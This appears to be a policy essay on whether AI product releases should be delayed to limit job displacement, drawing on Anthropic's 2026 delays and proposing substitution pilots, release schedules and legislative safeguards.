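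Anthropic made two decisions that some news reports treated as one. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. Dario Amodei confirmed this pause in a November essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the training delay proactive and not a response to any incident.

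None of these decisions depended on how many buyers would use the model in place of a person, and decisions under the legislation that Amodei wants wouldn't either. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that outside bodies test every model above a certain amount of training compute, and that the US government be able to block a model whose risks are unacceptable. Amodei would limit that power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The essay proposes other measures for job losses, such as better statistics, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the losses are large and permanent, long-term income support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for AI legislation, none of which is about jobs.

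Capability thresholds make sense for these dangers. Nobody legitimately sells biological weapons, so a model that could design one would displace no legitimate sales, and there would be no diversion ratio to measure. Hacking is a partial exception, because companies pay security testers to break into their systems. But the contracts those testers lost to a model would reflect only its legal use, and the damage would come from a few criminals.

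Market substitution also causes harm more gradually. A single release could permanently give an attacker a dangerous model, so the check has to come before anyone outside the company has access. Illustrators, by contrast, lose orders over months, and a developer that sees this happening can still raise the price or limit use. A substitution rule could therefore rely partly on early sales data, which a rule against biological weapons cannot. But it would have to be an additional check after the capability tests, because a model could pass one and fail the other.

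### Slowing the whole economy's adoption

In its Economic Policy Framework, published with Amodei's June essay, Anthropic (2026) sorts its recommendations by the US unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it favors preparation, such as training grants and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and add help for particular industries. If unemployment rose above its historical peak, Anthropic expects the country would need new taxes and lasting income support.

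Anthropic also says that at the 10 percent level it would support regulations and incentives that manage the pace of displacement. The rule would have to bind every firm, it says, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market" to the rest.

A 10 percent trigger would respond to a national crisis but not to the collapse of one trade. The US labor force has about 170 million people, so if all 1.7 million general secretaries and administrative assistants lost their jobs and found no other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only one percentage point. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment and labor's share of income, but national averages of these would also barely change if a small trade collapsed.

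By the time unemployment reached 10 percent, the products responsible would already be on sale, so the government would have to restrict them, which is harder than delaying new ones. The framework also does not say which products to slow down. The government could use substitution data to choose them once unemployment reached the threshold.

Anthropic has an interest in a trigger that doesn't affect its current products, but its point about acting alone is sound, and applies more strongly to jobs than to safety. Holding back a model that deceives people protects Anthropic's own customers from that deception whatever its rivals do, but if it holds back a translation tool, clients can buy another company's and translators lose the same work. Amodei argues in his November essay that one company's good practices spread because job candidates start asking other companies for them. That might work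 for something inexpensive, such as publishing the results of a pilot, but it is less likely to work for giving up sales. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, acknowledges that voluntary action cannot replace a government response that holds companies to the same standard.

#### Brakes on use

The "brakes" that Brookings describes are meant to slow automation while AI adoption continues, and most of them bind employers or service providers instead of developers. Illinois, for example, prohibits community colleges from replacing teachers with AI but still lets teachers use it. Bills in several states would similarly protect truck drivers and media workers, or make employers assess the effect on jobs before they automate core tasks. A brake on use can therefore block automation while permitting augmentation with the same model. A delayed release holds back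 both, so anyone proposing one has to explain why a brake on use would not be enough. The best explanation is that there are far fewer developers than employers to check.

Several laws and bills already attach consequences to AI's effects on jobs. Some require companies to disclose those effects (Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026). One bill would create a tax (Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026), and another deals with unemployment benefits (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, 2026).

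| Law or bill | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices, since 2025 | Mass layoff | Employer states whether AI played a part |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15, since October 2026 | Mass layoff | Employer states whether AI or other technology played a part |
| California SB 951, from July 2027 | Mass layoff, relocation or termination caused by AI | Notice to workers; quarterly state summary |
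| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal bill) | AI-related layoffs | Report to the Department of Labor |
| New York bills described by Brookings | Employer replaces workers | Tax or loss of subsidies |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (federal bill) | Sales of AI, at a rate that rises with unemployment | Tax that pays for public jobs |
| Sen. Wyden's bill (federal) | Jump in unemployment | Up to 52 weeks of benefits |

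None of them delays a release. The disclosure laws also show that a rule could rely little on what employers report. In New York, no employer has cited AI in a layoff notice since the state began asking. But US employers blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, cited by Giella. Some companies may be hiding AI's role from the state, and others may be exaggerating it to investors, a practice that critics call "AI washing", according to Brookings. Layoff notices also cover only mass layoffs, so a freelancer who loses every client would never appear in one.

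### Building a rule

Klinova and Korinek's assessment gives developers questions to consider, but a rule would also need a numerical threshold and a consequence for crossing it. The imagined podcast transcription tool, which charges $1 where a freelancer charges $60 and replaces freelancers on 700 of every 1,000 transcripts, is a possible test case.

#### Choosing the service

The share replaced depends on how the rule defines the market. If the market is podcast transcripts, the tool replaces 70 percent of it. If the developer also counts 9,000 medical and court transcripts that the tool is not accurate enough to produce, the share is 7 percent. The developer will prefer the wider definition, and the freelancers will prefer the narrower one.

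Merger regulators have a test for settling how broadly to define a market. They start with the narrowest group of products and ask whether a single seller of all of them could profitably raise the price by about 5 percent. If too many customers would leave, the regulators add the next closest product and ask again. Few podcasters would switch to a medical transcriber, so the market for podcast transcription probably stays narrow. The test needs data on how customers respond to prices, which many freelance trades lack, but it gives both sides less room to choose the market's boundaries themselves.

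A substitution rule is harder to apply to general models, because the same model translates, drafts contracts and writes code, and its developer can't remove one skill cleanly. A filter that refused to translate would also stop a tenant from reading a landlord's letter, and professional users would word their requests to get past it. The developer could instead limit the features that make a model convenient for a trade, such as bulk uploads, subtitle formats, connections to agencies' software, and low prices for large volumes. Evidence from Pixiv supports this approach, because AI pictures became common there only when a product made for anime came out, months after more general tools.

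But a capable AI agent needs less packaging because it can open the files and run the software itself, so limits on features would work worst for the most capable models. No one can test every service that a general model might replace. A developer could start by testing the ten paid services where use is growing fastest, according to its own logs, and let workers' organizations nominate others.

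#### Running the pilot

A developer can use a waiting list as an experiment by admitting people in random order. Suppose that over three months, podcasters still waiting for a transcription tool buy 1,000 transcripts from freelancers, while an equal number who have the tool buy 300. The tool has replaced 70 percent of its users' freelance orders. OpenAI could have run this comparison on the DALL·E 2 waiting list by asking both groups what they had spent on illustration.

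But most people on such a list have never paid for the human service. A pilot of Google Translate's app in 2010 would have enrolled mostly travelers who had never hired a translator, so it would have recorded almost no orders lost by translators. The developer would have to recruit people who recently bought the human service, then weight the results to match the market. Even then, a pilot would only partly answer the objection that substitution data arrive too late.

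Rival products complicate the comparison further. If a similar tool is already on sale, podcasters without the new tool might buy only 400 transcripts from freelancers, and podcasters with it might buy 300. The new tool has then taken 100 orders from freelancers, or 10 percent of the original 1,000. If a rule counts only each product's own effect, it could allow every tool after the first, even if together they ended the trade. But a rule based on the total loss would delay the new tool for losses that earlier tools caused, and the delay would bring back very few orders.

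The product's own effect indicates whether delaying it would help anyone, while the total effect indicates whether the workers need help, which at that point has to come from something other than a release date. Under this approach only the first seller is delayed, which rewards imitators unless the rule holds similar products to the same schedule.

#### Measuring the loss

A substitution rule should use billings rather than orders alone, because workers in Lehr and Restrepo's pricing model kept every job but lost a third of their income. If the 300 podcasters who still pay a freelancer bargain the price down from $60 to $40, orders fall by 70 percent and billings by 80 percent.

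The developer can influence the result by running the pilot with a high price or a weak version, then lowering the price or improving the model after approval. It can also choose customers who are unlikely to switch. The regulator should therefore select the buyers at random and approve only the version and price tested. This could require frequent new pilots. ABC News reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

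Checking a pilot also requires access to the company's records. Safety work provides a precedent: CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Auditors of a pilot would need similar access to sales and price plans. Freelancers also have an incentive to overstate their losses in a survey, so invoices are better evidence than either side's recollections.

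#### The number of workers and how fast they leave

The same loss of billings calls for different schedules depending on how easily workers can leave. Let d be the share of paid hours that AI will take over and m the reallocation rate. If nobody joins the trade, the workforce after T years is (1 − m)^T of its original size. To avoid a surplus of workers, it must have shrunk to 1 − d by the time the release is complete, so

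T = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − m)

| Share of paid hours lost (d) | Years needed if 4% leave each year | Years needed if 10% leave | Years needed if 25% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 8.7 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 29.5 | 11.4 | 4.2 |

The formula assumes that hours fall evenly over the period and that cheaper service creates no new work for people. It also leaves out any departures that the announcement speeds up, so the real periods could be shorter.

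Even so, no developer will spend eleven years releasing a transcription tool. Suppose a trade has 1,000 freelancers, 10 percent of them move to other work each year, and the release leaves enough work for 300. An immediate release leaves 700 more freelancers than the work can support. A one-year delay, with notice, reduces that to 600. Short delays can prevent most of the harm only where the loss is small or people already change jobs often. Where the loss is large and workers can't easily change jobs, a delay of about a year does little, and the money it costs would be better spent helping them directly.

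The total number of workers affected matters because other employers can absorb 1,000 transcribers more easily than a million clerks looking for the same few kinds of job. Applying the rule only above a minimum number of workers would also save the cost of testing products that affect very few people. But it would leave out small trades, whose members each lose just as much.

#### The threshold and the end date

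No study has established how much substitution is too much. If the threshold were 30 percent, developers would design pilots to measure just below it. They would have less reason to do this under a sliding schedule, in which products with low substitution launch immediately and the rest open to one group of customers at a time.

How much buyers lose by waiting depends on the order of the groups. For every 1,000 transcripts that podcasters used to buy, freelancers lose $42,000 in billings and the buyers who switch to the tool save $41,300, less the cost of any errors. Suppose the low price also leads podcasters to order another 50,000 transcripts, each worth $5 more to them than it costs, which adds $250,000 in benefits. A full delay would then cost buyers about $290,000 to keep $42,000 in freelancers' billings. Deaf listeners, who depend on transcripts, would lose as well.

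The developer could avoid most of that cost by opening the tool first to podcasters who have not paid for transcripts in the past year, much as OpenAI at first allowed only noncommercial pictures. Some existing clients would open new accounts to get the low price, so the restriction would weaken each month. It would still cost buyers far less than withholding the tool from everyone.

A rule that protects jobs should have a fixed end date. Anthropic will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, which makes sense because a model could be dangerous on any date. But a job rule that lasted until workers had adjusted might never end, because a protected trade keeps attracting newcomers, as New Jersey's gas stations did. A date announced in advance also gives workers a reason to start looking for other work. An extension should require a new pilot and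 a new vote, so that the restriction ends by default.

### Rivals and competition law

Competition limits how long any delay can last. According to ABC News, Amodei says that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Those figures are for the most advanced models, and a product as ordinary as the podcast tool may have no lead. The argument for measuring substitution is that mediocre products can displace many workers, but these products are also the easiest to copy. Delaying release is therefore least effective in the cases that only a substitution measure would catch.

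Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. Their developers cannot raise the price or close access later, and a US rule would not stop a foreign company from publishing one. Casar's bill would tax the company that runs the model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, so it would cover foreign models used by American firms. But tax officials would have to decide why a firm had cut its costs, a question that New York employers have so far avoided answering. The tax also might not apply to a podcaster who stops hiring a freelancer, since the podcaster may have no workforce to reduce.

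Developers could not just agree on a release schedule, because US antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or fix prices, even for a good cause. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's defense of its ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that a defense cannot rest on the idea that competition itself is harmful. An agreement among developers to protect illustrators from cheap pictures would probably fail for the same reason.

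Companies may still lobby together for a law that sets the schedule, and such a law would remove the need for an agreement between them. In practice, therefore, legislation is required to meet the condition in Anthropic's framework that every firm follow the same rule. The agency in charge would have to keep each company's pilot data confidential, since rivals could use one another's planned prices and launch dates to coordinate.

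### Who decides

Jackson approves of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The argument is stronger for jobs, because a developer's reputation suffers if its model deceives customers, but it earns money from every order that moves from a freelancer to its product. Developers also have no special knowledge of what a transcriber's income is worth compared with cheaper transcripts, and in the pricing models a moderate change in that judgment turned a slow release into a withheld product.

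A government agency making this decision would face political pressure. Amodei wants the power to block releases on safety grounds limited to four risks, with protections against political favoritism. A power to delay products that replace workers would be much broader, because nearly every useful AI product replaces someone's paid work. Each trade would have a reason to lobby for its own delay, and a large union would probably have more success than a few thousand scattered freelancers. An agency staffed to test for hacking and biological weapons would also know little about markets such as subtitling.

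The best safeguard is to separate the measurement from the decision. Statisticians could run the pilots and publish the results, perhaps in the government unit Anthropic has proposed to track AI's effects by sector. Anthropic's $200 million research fund for policy trials could pay for the first pilots. Legislators would set the schedule and the latest end date beforehand, without knowing which products they would affect. Neither group could then delay a particular product as a favor, though legislators could still write the schedule to protect a particular trade.

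Some data collection could start without any power to delay releases. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes a bill, then awaiting the governor's signature, that would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce. Developers could voluntarily run the random waiting lists at little cost and publish the results. If these pilots failed to predict later losses in billings, a legislature would know not to base release dates on them.
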